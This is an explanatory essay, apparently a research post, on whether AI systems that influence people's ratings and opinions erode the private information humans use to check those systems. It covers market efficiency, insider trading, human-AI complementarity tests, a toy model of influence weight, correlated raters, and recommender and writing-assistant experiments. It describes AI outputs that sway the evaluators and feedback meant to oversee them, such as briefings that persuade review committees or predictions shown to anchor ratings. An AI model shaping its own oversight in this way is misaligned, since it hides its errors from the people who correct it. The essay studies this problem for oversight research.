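# Does AI influence on people's preferences destroy what people know better than the AI?

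## What do people know about their own preferences that an AI system does not?

Many AI systems act on an estimate of what somebody wants. A recommender system predicts which items, such as films, a user will like, and selects or ranks them accordingly. Developers train most chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of people's choices, rate highly. Users also judge the results when they rate a film, pick the better of two answers, or complain. RLHF depends on those judgments being accurate, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025).

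People can help check what an AI system infers about their preferences because they have information it lacks. A viewer knows how much she enjoyed a film, while the recommender has to infer it from her viewing history, the ratings of people with similar histories and perhaps the minute at which she stopped watching. Her knowledge of her own enjoyment is a private signal, meaning information that a person has about a question and the AI system lacks. To check the system, we need her information advantage, which is what we can still learn about the truth from her judgment once we have taken into account everything the system knows. She can have a private signal and fail to pass it on. If she remembers being bored but gives four stars because the site predicted four stars, her rating adds almost nothing to what the site already had.

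That last case causes the problem, because software that estimates what people want usually also affects what they want, or what they say they want. It chooses what they see, puts a predicted score beside the title, or generates fluent arguments to persuade them. It is an open question whether human judgment can still serve as a check on the system under this influence. The vocabulary for discussing that question comes largely from financial economics, where researchers have studied investors who know something that the market price does not reflect for more than half a century.

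### Market prices and insiders

The efficient market hypothesis holds that the prices of traded assets already reflect the available information about their value. Fama (1970), *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" that information. As Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* describes it, traders who see evidence that a share will be worth more compete to buy it, which pushes the price up until it reflects what they know. Someone who notices the same evidence after that can't profit from it.

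Fama gave the idea a testable form. Let Φ stand for some body of information, and let x be the amount by which the next price departs from the price projected on the basis of Φ. The market is efficient with respect to Φ if

E(x | Φ) = 0

or in words, if the errors average out to zero for anyone who knows Φ and nothing else. Such a person can be quite sure that today's price is wrong and still have no idea whether it is too high or too low. No trading rule that uses only Φ can expect to beat the normal return.

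Economists distinguish three forms of the efficient market hypothesis by what Φ contains. In the weak form, Φ contains only past prices. The semi-strong form adds obviously public information, such as earnings announcements. The strong form is the claim that market prices reflect all information, including what only insiders know.

The evidence that Fama reviewed generally supported the first two forms. In one study of 940 stock splits, prices rose in the months before the split and then, on average, stopped moving, even though 672 of the companies later raised their dividends by more than the average firm. Investors had apparently read the split as good news about dividends and priced it in by the end of the month in which it happened. There was evidence against the strong form from the start. Specialists on the New York Stock Exchange, the dealers who ran the trading in particular shares,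 seemed to profit from a book of unfilled orders that other investors could not see. Myron Scholes examined large sales of existing shares and found that the price fell most when the seller was the company itself or one of its officers.

Insider trading became the standard test. If the price already reflected what a company's officers knew, their purchases would earn only the normal return. A persistent excess means that they could predict the direction of the price's error, which strong-form efficiency rules out. Jaffe (1974), in *Special Information and Insider Trading*, found such an excess. According to Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, Jaffe also found that outsiders could profit by copying the insiders for up to eight months after the trades became public. Nejat Seyhun's 1986 study confirmed the insiders' profits but not the outsiders', and attributed Jaffe's finding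 about outsiders to a pricing model that underestimated the normal return on small companies' shares. The two studies reached different conclusions about how fast public information enters the price, but both found that private information was missing from it.

Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading*, measured insiders' advantage. They built a hypothetical fund that bought whatever shares American officers and directors bought in their own companies between 1975 and 1996, on the day of the purchase, and held them for six months. It earned more than 6% a year beyond what its mix of shares would normally return. About a quarter of that gain came within five days and half within a month, as prices adjusted. A matching fund of the shares that insiders sold showed no significant abnormal return in either direction. Executives often sell because they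 need cash or hold too much of one company, which may be why their sales revealed so little about future returns. Insiders' actions don't always reflect what they know, and the same may be true of people's clicks and star ratings.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, applied the market idea to AI systems. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines two properties, each relative to an observer and a domain. A system is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. It is instrumentally efficient relative to you if its strategy always does at least as well, by the system's own preferences, as the best strategy you can think of. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to an ordinary player. When it makes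 a move that looks like a blunder, the player should conclude that they have missed something.

Epistemic efficiency does not require omniscience. The article's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence could not be expected to know the exact number, and its estimate will be off. But a human should not expect to know in advance that the estimate will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could follow any reasoning that led the human to that prediction and would then correct its estimate.

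This argument is strong for reasoning but much weaker for observation. If a human and a machine look at the same star, the machine has probably looked harder, and the human can contribute only thoughts that the machine could also have had. The argument fails if the human has a measurement that the machine has never seen. The Arbital article allows for this in passing when it dismisses anyone who claims to predict 10% moves in large companies' share prices "using public information". A footnote to *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more explicit. It concedes that a person who knows something that other traders do not know, or have not yet realised, may be able to make money from it.

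A commenter on the Arbital article offers a short proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task. The proof assumes that the superintelligence corrects any bias it is aware of, and that it is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors left in its own predictions. If a human could foresee one of those errors, the superintelligence could too, and would already have removed it. The logic is valid, but the second assumption is false wherever the human has relevant data that the system lacks. In Fama's notation, if x is the prediction error and Φ is the system's information, E(x | Φ) can be zero while E(x | Φ, s) is not, where s is something only one person has seen.

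Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the same thread that very few arguments about superintelligence need epistemic efficiency. He argued that real systems are smarter than people in some ways and not in others, and that little about safety changes when they become smarter in every way. Yudkowsky replied that efficiency is still plausible given enough cognitive power, but granted that people often assume it when a weaker assumption would do. Christiano's picture is more useful here because it allows that a system may be efficient on questions about stars but not on questions about a particular person's evening.

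### Preferences as inside knowledge

People's own preferences are probably the subject on which they are most likely to know something an AI system does not. On most other subjects, people have an advantage only because they happen to have read things the system has not, and they lose it once the system's gaps are filled. Jain and colleagues compared an AI rater with human raters on fact-checking. The AI was more accurate than the humans' majority vote overall, by 87.7% to 80.6%. The humans did better only on the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, where the AI's own confidence was low, scoring 71.3% to its 60.5%. More recently, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that humans were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, report 12.7% on a different set of tasks. Lucky guesses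 must account for some of these cases.

People's advantage over an AI system seems more secure when the subject is their own preferences, because the evidence originates with them. If a person is bored, for example, only she feels that boredom, and no database contains it until she says or does something. There is also an intuition, harder to pin down, that she cannot be wrong about her preferences in the way she can be wrong about a date or a dosage.

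In *Human-AI Complementarity*, DeepMind researchers Bridgers, Jain, Greig and colleagues (2024) proposed a programme for combining human and AI judgments to oversee AI. They gave human values as one reason people would stay involved. Values keep evolving, they wrote, and humans are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on questions about them. They thought an AI system might become good at predicting how it ought to behave in unfamiliar settings, but was unlikely to work out what people want in completely new ones without asking them.

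A commenter disagreed on two grounds. The first was that people's answers don't directly reveal some underlying truth. Answers change with context and framing, and they need interpretation before they can lead to good decisions. People sometimes reject their own answer when asked about it, perhaps in favour of a process that involves no human at all, which would be a paradox if humans were always right about their values. The second was that AI systems will become good enough to predict human behaviour in new contexts, and any safety plan that relies on their ignorance of people will then fail.

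Bridgers, replying for the authors, dropped the word "accurate" and conceded that people can misjudge or misstate their values when they are hurried or when someone puts the question badly. The reply kept the weaker claim that "humans are definitionally the source of information about human values". On this view, if no human would endorse an action even under the best conditions for thinking it over, the action does not accord with human values. The commenter accepted this but drew the opposite conclusion. A committee that reviews an AI's proposals is a physical system, the commenter argued, so a good enough predictor could work out its verdict without convening it. The prediction might even be safer, since someone could manipulate a committee that actually meets. The authors asked how anybody would know that the predictions were accurate, and saw no way to find out without human input at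 some point.

The commenter seems right that being the source of a fact confers no lasting advantage in knowing it. A man is the source of the facts about his taste in food, but his wife may still order for him correctly every time. His taste determines whether her predictions are true, but it doesn't prevent her from making them. Still, the authors' last question is a good one, and it raises a more serious problem than either side recognized in the thread. Testing a predictor of human judgments requires comparing its predictions with judgments people actually make, and the comparison is meaningful only if the predictor has not shaped those judgments. If a system forecasts that a committee will approve its proposal, and the committee approves it after reading the system's briefing, the forecast may have been accurate or the briefing may have been persuasive.

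### Learning what a person wants and changing it

A person can lose an information advantage over an AI system when the system predicts her preferences better or when it influences them. Suppose a viewer's enjoyment of a film merits two stars, but the recommender estimates four. In the case of prediction, the recommender gathers more evidence about her, or about people like her, and lowers its estimate to two. Her rating then adds no information because the system has corrected its error. Similarly, an insider loses her advantage when her purchases move the share price, making it more accurate by incorporating what she knows. Each honest rating the viewer submits also gives the recommender some of her knowledge.

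In the case of influence, she sees the predicted four stars and reports three. The visible gap between her and the system has halved, so a developer who measures agreement will record an improvement. But if her enjoyment has not changed, the system is still wrong by two stars. Similarly, a director who knows that a company is in trouble might see its healthy share price, decide that things cannot be so bad, and not sell, so the price stays wrong. If the prediction changes how much the viewer actually enjoys the film, somewhat as a high share price can improve a company's prospects, it is unclear what the system's estimate should be compared with.

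It is uncertain how well AI can already predict people's preferences. Language models reproduce the opinions of groups fairly well. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes one project whose generated answers closely matched patterns in the US General Social Survey, and another in which models forecast the results of economic field experiments but had blind spots around gender, ethnicity and social norms. Individuals appear to be harder to predict. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that giving a language model a richer description of a person does not make it a faithful stand-in for them. Some of the DeepMind researchers have since left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit, and in its launch post, *Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*, they expect people to have strengths that complement AI "for many years to come". That may be optimistic,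 given how quickly AI systems are improving. But even if prediction eventually removes people's advantage, their judgments will remain a sound test of whether a system is right about them.

An AI system can influence people's preferences without understanding those people well. Even a crude recommender with a badly wrong estimate of a viewer's rating can show her that estimate before asking for her own. In a market, a company's later results will expose the mistake if its director talks herself out of what she knows. If the recommender's estimate sways the viewer, no later record will reveal what she thought of the film, because only she knew.

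Does AI influence remove all the independent information in people's judgments, or does some remain when those judgments have only partly shifted? And can someone who knows how the system influenced the judgments still use them to find the system's errors?

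## How much information is lost when a system moves the judgments people make about it?

Let Y be the truth about some matter, H a person's judgment of it, and A everything the system knows. The person's information advantage is zero when H and Y are independent given A. Among cases where the system has the same information, a higher judgment from the person then does not make a higher truth any more likely. Suppose a recommender predicts four stars for each of a thousand viewers. If the viewers who then report two stars enjoyed the film as much, on average, as those who report five, their ratings are useless for finding the recommender's errors. If the low raters enjoyed it even slightly less, the ratings add information to the prediction.

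This is easy to confuse with a condition that means nearly the opposite, that H and A are independent given Y. Many models of human–AI teams assume this second condition, under which the person's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes it as an idealised setting in which neither side has access to the other's output. A system that shows people its answer before they give their own breaks the assumption. But people's mistakes can depend on the system's to any degree, and people can still have a useful information advantage when there is a good deal of dependence.

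### Swapping doctors' decisions

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) turned the definition into a statistical test in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. The test goes beyond comparing accuracy, because an expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information the algorithm lacks. In their example, an outcome depends on two factors. The algorithm observes only one but uses it precisely, while the expert observes both but notes only whether each is high or low. The algorithm can be more accurate, but no amount of further training on its own data would give it the expert's information about the other factor.

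The test uses pairs of cases with identical inputs to the algorithm. For each pair, researchers toss a coin and, on heads, swap the expert's two judgments. They count the errors in the shuffled data and repeat the shuffle many times. If the expert relied only on the algorithm's inputs, the swaps should not change the number of errors on average. If the original data contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, the expert could distinguish cases that the algorithm could not. When identical pairs are scarce, researchers can use nearly identical ones, with a somewhat higher risk of a false positive.

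Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 patients who came to the emergency department of one of three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Physicians deciding whether to admit such patients can consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score based on nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient had an adverse outcome, such as needing urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or dying within 30 days.

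By that standard the score was arguably better than the physicians. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everybody with a score above 1 would have been correct for 60% of patients and would have caught 98% of the adverse outcomes, compared with the physicians' 99%. Yet in 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have made the results worse in 42 pairs, better in 2, and no different in the rest. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The physicians evidently knew things the score did not reflect. For example, they could ask whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not among the score's nine inputs.

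Later work found the same pattern elsewhere in the data and in another specialty. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) compared emergency patients with the same risk score and found that physicians' decisions still predicted adverse outcomes at most values of the score. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) studied the diagnosis of collapsed lungs from chest X-rays. Algorithms often beat the doctors on average, but for nearly 30% of patients the doctors' judgments could improve on the best available algorithm.

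This test is harder to run on preferences, because it requires a record of the truth that does not depend on the judgment. The hospitals knew what happened to each patient over the following month, but a recommender's developer has no independent record of what viewers enjoyed. Alur and colleagues also set aside cases in which a forecast changes the outcome, which would include a predicted score that changes how much people enjoy the film.

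### The marginal value of a judgment

The swap test can show that an information advantage exists, but it does not measure how large the advantage is. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, provide a measure. They define the value of a signal, v, as the reduction in expected loss that somebody could achieve by making the best possible use of it, compared with having no signal at all. The marginal value of one signal given another is what it adds for somebody who already has the other:

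v(H | A) = v(H, A) − v(A)

Amin and colleagues mostly study the reverse quantity, v(A | H), which is what an AI system adds to a person's knowledge. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* that the same kind of measure can also show what people contribute beyond an AI's predictions. With logarithmic loss, a common way to score probability forecasts, the marginal value is measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds. The value in bits is zero exactly when H and Y are independent given A.

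A signal can be much more informative in combination with another than alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, means the patient has a 6.5% probability of disease, which is probably too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their mistakes are independent, the probability rises to 83.1%. Now suppose the doctor flags patients simply because the system has flagged them. She still detects 70% of cases, so her record looks as good as before, but the probability of disease when both flag a patient is now only 6.5%.

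### A toy model of influence

Most influence lies somewhere between independence and copying. A simple model shows how much information remains in these cases. Its numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not describe any real system.

Let T be a person's own valuation of an item, A the system's estimate of it, and D the system's error, so that T = A + D. Assume that D averages out to zero for anyone who knows only A, which makes the system efficient with respect to its own information. The person reports

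H = (1 − λ)T + λA + noise

where λ is the influence weight, running from 0 for a person who ignores the system to 1 for a person who adopts its estimate. The noise covers mood, carelessness and slips of the finger. Subtracting the system's estimate from the report gives

H − A = (1 − λ)D + noise

The gap between the report and the estimate therefore still contains the system's error, but the influence multiplies that error term by 1 − λ and leaves the noise unchanged. This multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the error term divided by the variance of the noise, by (1 − λ)². If the error term and the noise are both normally distributed, one report gives the system ½ log₂(1 + the signal-to-noise ratio) bits of information. The table assumes that D and the noise have equal variance.

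| Influence weight λ | Signal-to-noise ratio | Information in one report (bits) | Reports needed to match one uninfluenced report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.25 | about 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

One experiment with altered predictions measured a weight of about 0.35, which halves the information in a single report. A developer can make up for that by collecting about 2.4 times as many reports, since averaging cancels the noise. A weight of 0.9 requires a hundred times as many, which may be feasible for a streaming service but not for a committee of twelve. The reports have to concern the same error, as they would if they came from many viewers whose enjoyment of slow films the system overestimates by a similar amount.

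There is some evidence that people do mix their own view with the system's in roughly this way. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathologists made estimates on their own and then again with an AI's suggestion. Across 560 estimates, the pathologists' final answers reflected a weight of 0.55 on their own estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. These weights add up to almost one, as they should if people are taking a weighted average. The pathologists moved towards the AI's suggestion whether it was better or worse than their own estimate. I do not expect a single weight to hold everywhere, however, since people presumably pay less attention to a prediction they find absurd.

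### When the noise comes before the pull

The losses in the table depend on when the noise enters. Suppose the viewer's impression of the film is noisy to begin with, and she then moves from that impression towards the prediction. If S = T + noise is her impression, her report is

H = (1 − λ)S + λA

Now the pull shrinks the noise along with the error, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. A developer who knows λ can recover the rater's impression exactly, as S = (H − λA)/(1 − λ), for any λ below 1. If λ is 0.5, the site predicted four stars, and she reported three, then her impression was two stars. The system moved her report halfway to its own estimate without destroying any information.

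In this version of the model, the pull can even make her report more accurate, because her impression and the system's estimate both contain errors, and averaging them cancels part of each. When the two errors have equal variance, a report halfway between the impression and the estimate has half the squared error of her impression alone. A person who is unsure what she thinks may therefore be right to give some weight to a good prediction.

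Some noise nearly always enters after the prediction has pulled the viewer's judgment, and rounding alone is enough to lose information. If a viewer's impression is two stars, the prediction is four and λ = 0.9, her judgment moves to 3.8, and she clicks four if the site accepts only whole stars. A viewer whose impression was four also clicks four, so even a developer who knows λ can't tell the two viewers apart.

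### When nobody knows the influence weight

A developer who does not know λ can't tell whether the system made a small error or a large one that its influence partly hid. A one-star gap between the prediction and the rating might mean that the system was wrong by one star and the viewer ignored it, or that it was wrong by two and she moved halfway. If the developer assumes that λ is zero, the system looks more accurate than it is. With λ at 0.35, its typical error appears 35% smaller once the noise has averaged out. More ratings of the same kind make the developer more confident in the wrong number. Estimating λ requires some variation in what people see, which the developer could create by randomising it.

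However, the ratings still show the direction of the error. As long as λ is below 1, they fall below the estimate on average when the estimate is too high. Epistemic efficiency concerns the direction of errors, so a system with such a bias is not efficient relative to somebody who has these ratings. The developer could lower the estimate by the observed gap, show viewers the new one and ask again. Each round would leave a fraction λ of the remaining error. At λ = 0.5, an error of two stars falls to one and then to a half, while at λ = 0.9 it takes about seven rounds to halve the error. This works only for a report shift, in which the system changes what people say they prefer but not the preference itself. If T moves too, the value the developer is trying to estimate changes between rounds.

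Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, analyse a related problem, in which a decision-maker has her own judgment and an AI's forecast but does not know how closely the forecast tracks the truth. If she knew the full joint distribution, she could benefit from any forecast that was not completely redundant. Without it, she can guarantee an improvement only under stricter conditions. This is easiest when her errors and the AI's are negatively correlated. If they are positively correlated, the forecast has to be better, or her own judgment worse, in proportion to the correlation. The same algebra applies if we swap the roles and ask when a developer can safely use people's ratings to correct a system, so the ratings may contain information that the developer cannot safely use.

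### When the judgment comes from the system

At λ = 1 the report is the system's estimate plus noise. The same thing happens whenever a person's judgment depends on T only through A. This is true of someone who rates a film she hasn't seen by its predicted score, and of a reviewer who assesses a long document only from the system's summary, at least on whatever the summary omits. Both may think hard and write persuasive reasons, but processing a signal cannot add information about the truth that the signal lacked. Knowing that λ = 1 does not help either, because recovering the person's impression would require dividing by zero.

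*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) applies the same principle in the opposite direction, to medical AI systems whose inputs reflect what a clinician has already concluded. Such a system can predict well and still add nothing to the clinician's assessment. Likewise, a person who faithfully copies an accurate system will be about as accurate as the system but add no information to it. The emergency physicians did add information to the risk score, even though they were arguably less accurate than it was.

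### A hundred raters with one shared pull

Developers usually deal with noisy ratings by asking more people, which works well only if the raters' errors are independent. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper limits on the set's precision "remarkably low".

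The formula follows from the variance of an average. Suppose n raters each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ. Their average then has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Independent raters would need to number only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

to reach the same precision. A hundred raters whose errors correlate at 0.3 are therefore worth about 3.3 independent ones. However many more the developer recruits, the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so a million extra raters would add less than a tenth of a rater. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) solves the formula for the number of raters needed. At a correlation of 0.3 it takes 21 raters to match three independent ones, and no number can match four. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, found the result surprising enough to write a paper explaining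 the intuition behind it.

An AI system can create such a correlation by influencing everyone in the same way. If a hundred raters read the same flattering summary of a product before they judge it, each rater's error has a shared part and an individual part. Averaging the ratings removes the individual parts but leaves the shared one. A developer who had recorded what the raters saw and knew how strongly it affected them could subtract the shared part from every rating, and the remaining errors would be independent again. The damage comes from influence that nobody has recorded. That influence can also reach raters who never saw the system's output. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) describes how an AI's credibility label can influence some users of a social platform, whose visible judgments then influence others.

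Experts often agree closely without any AI. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Studies in medicine, economic modelling and sports forecasting found correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. These figures can't simply be used for ρ, which is the correlation between experts' errors, because they are correlations between experts' opinions, and well-informed people agree partly because they are right.

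Researchers have measured the errors of language model panels directly. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that judged pairs of answers had an average error correlation of 0.206, which made them equivalent to 3.51 independent judges even when all ten agreed. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. For the most correlated model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

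Human raters do not always have this problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found negligible correlation between votes from Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots, because voters rarely judge the same prompt. But that check measures correlation within prompts, so it would miss a bias that affects votes on every prompt, such as a general weakness for confident answers.

### Counting the same evidence twice

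People often treat overlapping sources as if they were independent, which economists call correlation neglect. Somebody who reads the same agency report in two newspapers may feel twice as sure of it. Amin and colleagues use correlation neglect to explain why AI assistance sometimes makes people's decisions worse. In their model, a person has some evidence and receives a recommendation from an AI that relies partly on the same evidence. The overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has.

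If she takes the overlap into account, the AI's recommendation can't make her decisions worse. If she neglects it, she counts the shared evidence twice. The recommendation still always improves her decisions when less than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers. With more overlap, a stronger AI helps, but a weak one makes her decisions worse because it offers too little new evidence to make up for the double counting. Whether the overlap is above or below half, a sufficiently capable AI would do better without her. When the overlap is very high, it is always best for either her or the AI to decide alone.

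Suppose a person's evidence is as informative as what everyone knew beforehand, and deciding alone gives her an expected squared error of 0.500. An AI gives her a recommendation based on evidence that is half as precise as hers, and she already has 85% of that evidence. Her error would fall to 0.496 if she made the best possible use of the recommendation, but it rises to 0.536 if she treats the recommendation as independent of her own evidence. At 60% overlap, the AI's evidence must be more than 0.4 times as precise as hers to help her, and above about 1.2 times, the AI alone does better than the two together. Once the overlap reaches 75%, there is no level of AI precision at which the two do best together.

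How common this is remains unclear. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extended the model and estimated it from an experiment in which 315 people answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with help from one of two older chatbots, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap but didn't establish how much of it people noticed. People also gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have. With so little trust, a weak AI could harm even somebody who ignored the overlap entirely only if the overlap exceeded 85%, and the estimated overlaps were only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. In this experiment the main problem was that people listened to the AI too little. GPT-4o alone scored 88%, while the people it assisted scored 85%.

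Developers can also fall into correlation neglect, like the reader with two newspapers, if they count people's ratings as independent confirmation of a predicted score. If viewers have moved their ratings halfway towards that score, the prediction itself produced part of the agreement.

### Correlation and lost information

People's judgments can correlate strongly with the system's output and still add information. In the toy model, suppose the system's estimates have a variance of 9 across films, while its errors and the noise in people's reports each have a variance of 1. With no influence, reports and estimates have a correlation of 0.90 because both track how good the films are, and each report adds half a bit of information to the system's estimate. When people copy the system completely, the correlation rises only to 0.95, but their reports add no information. If they copy carelessly,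 so that the noise has a variance of 9, the reports still add nothing but the correlation falls to 0.71, so a developer who picked raters for their low correlation with the system would choose careless copyists over viewers who judged for themselves.

People's errors can correlate with an AI's even when the AI has not influenced them. Byun and Wilder compared GPT-5's forecasts with human forecasts that other researchers had already collected without GPT-5's influence. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science survey experiments. A cautious method of combining the two sets of forecasts gave no improvement on ForecastBench and reduced the squared error slightly on the survey experiments, from 0.00524 to 0.00510.

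To tell whether influence has removed the information, we have to check whether people's judgments still vary with the truth among cases where the system gives the same output. Besides the judgments and outputs, this requires either a separate record of the truth, such as the hospitals had, or control over what people see before they answer.

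## How far do AI systems move what people say they want?

To measure this influence, researchers control what people see before they answer. They might show some people a high prediction and others a low one, or randomly assign chatbots that argue for opposite sides. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large enough difference between their answers must come from what they saw. Researchers can therefore detect the influence without knowing what any one person really enjoyed or wanted. Experiments like this on recommender systems go back more than twenty years, and those on language models use much the same design.

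### Ratings of films, television and jokes

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley and colleagues (2003) asked people to rate films they had already rated. When people saw no prediction, they mostly repeated their first rating. When they saw a "prediction" one point above or below their first rating, their new ratings moved towards it. People rated towards the displayed number whether or not it was accurate. The researchers pointed out that such ratings might be less useful for recommending films to other users, and that a manipulator could exploit the effect.

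Those users were recalling films they had seen some time before, and a memory may be easier to sway than a fresh impression. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) looked for anchoring, the influence of a previously seen number on a later judgment, in people who had just watched or read something. In their first experiment, 206 people watched the same little-known sitcom episode and rated it from one to five stars. The researchers told most of them that a recommender had predicted they would give it 1.5 or 4.5 stars, but both numbers were made up. Viewers who saw the high number before the episode gave it 3.48 stars on average, those who saw the low number gave it 2.78, and a control group with no number gave it 3.22. A three-star difference in the prediction therefore changed the average rating by 0.70 stars, or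 about 0.23 stars for each star of difference.

The effect on ratings was about as strong when viewers saw the number after the episode, just before rating it (3.43 stars against 2.88). By then the number couldn't have affected the viewing, so it seems to have changed the ratings people gave rather than how much they enjoyed the episode. This isn't conclusive, because some viewers may only work out how much they liked an episode when asked.

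Other viewers learned that the recommender was "in its early stages of development" and that its prediction was tentative. Their averages were 3.08 for the high number and 2.83 for the low one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. So people do not simply move towards any number they see. But each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a weak effect.

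For the second experiment, Adomavicius and colleagues built a working recommender and had 197 new people each watch a show they had not seen. The researchers showed each person the recommender's real prediction of their rating, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points, or no prediction. Ratings averaged 0.40 points above the real prediction in the raised group and 0.12 points below it in the lowered group, a difference of about 0.17 points for each point of difference in the prediction shown. Ratings averaged 0.13 points above the real prediction among people who saw it and 0.14 points above among people who saw no prediction.

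Those last two figures do not rule out that accurate predictions have an influence. In the linear model of the previous section, a system whose errors average out to zero pulls some viewers up and others down, so the average stays the same however strong the influence is. The ratings should instead cluster more tightly around the predictions. They did not noticeably do so here, as the standard deviation was 0.96 among people who saw the real prediction and 0.94 among people who saw none. But with about 50 people in each group, a pull of 0.17 would be hard to detect.

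The third experiment used jokes, which let the researchers test each person many times. Sixty-one people rated 50 jokes, then 40 more with predicted ratings beside them. Ten of those predictions were genuine, and the researchers had moved the other 30 up or down by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for each point of alteration, and the effect was linear across the whole range. The toy model uses this 0.35 as its influence weight. The correlation between the alteration and the change in rating varied a good deal from person to person, from −0.27 to 0.87, with an average of 0.37. With 40 jokes per person, chance alone would produce some of that spread, but probably not all of it.

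The journal version of this work, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), again describes the effect as linear and dependent on how reliable the system seems. It is less clear whether high or low predictions affect ratings more. In the first experiment, only the low prediction clearly moved ratings away from the control group's. Among the 102 people in the second experiment who happened to watch the same comedy, only the raised prediction had a clear effect. The researchers concluded that the difference depends on the show.

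Recommendations also affect what people say they would pay. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* describes three experiments with digital songs. The prices people named moved with recommendations that the researchers had assigned at random, and with real recommendations that the researchers had altered. In the third experiment, people had to listen to a sample before naming a price, and the recommendation still affected the price. If they had relied on the recommendation only because they did not know the song, hearing a sample should have removed most of the effect.

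In the three rating experiments, a recommender that people believed was working normally moved their ratings between a sixth and a third of the way to its prediction. If the shift were a sixth, a developer in the toy model would need only about 1.5 times as many ratings to make up for the influence.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A recommender shows people a number they can move towards. A writing assistant goes further by supplying words to express their view. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the rest received suggested continuations from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers had secretly prompted to argue for one side.

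People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good for society, and an assistant critical of social media had an equally large effect in the opposite direction. Some of the effect came from convenience, since it was largest among people who finished quickly. But it also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes on the task, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

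In a survey later in the same session, 45% of the people who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Each assistant shifted the survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations and the opinions in the posts by about 0.5. The comparison is rough because the two scales differ, but people seem to have expressed more of the assistant's opinion in their posts than they adopted. Anyone who inferred their attitudes from the posts would have greatly overestimated how far those attitudes had moved.

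A larger follow-up, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, covers two experiments with 2,582 people. In a survey after the writing, their attitudes had again moved towards the AI's position. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the topics included the death penalty and voting by felons, and the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale.

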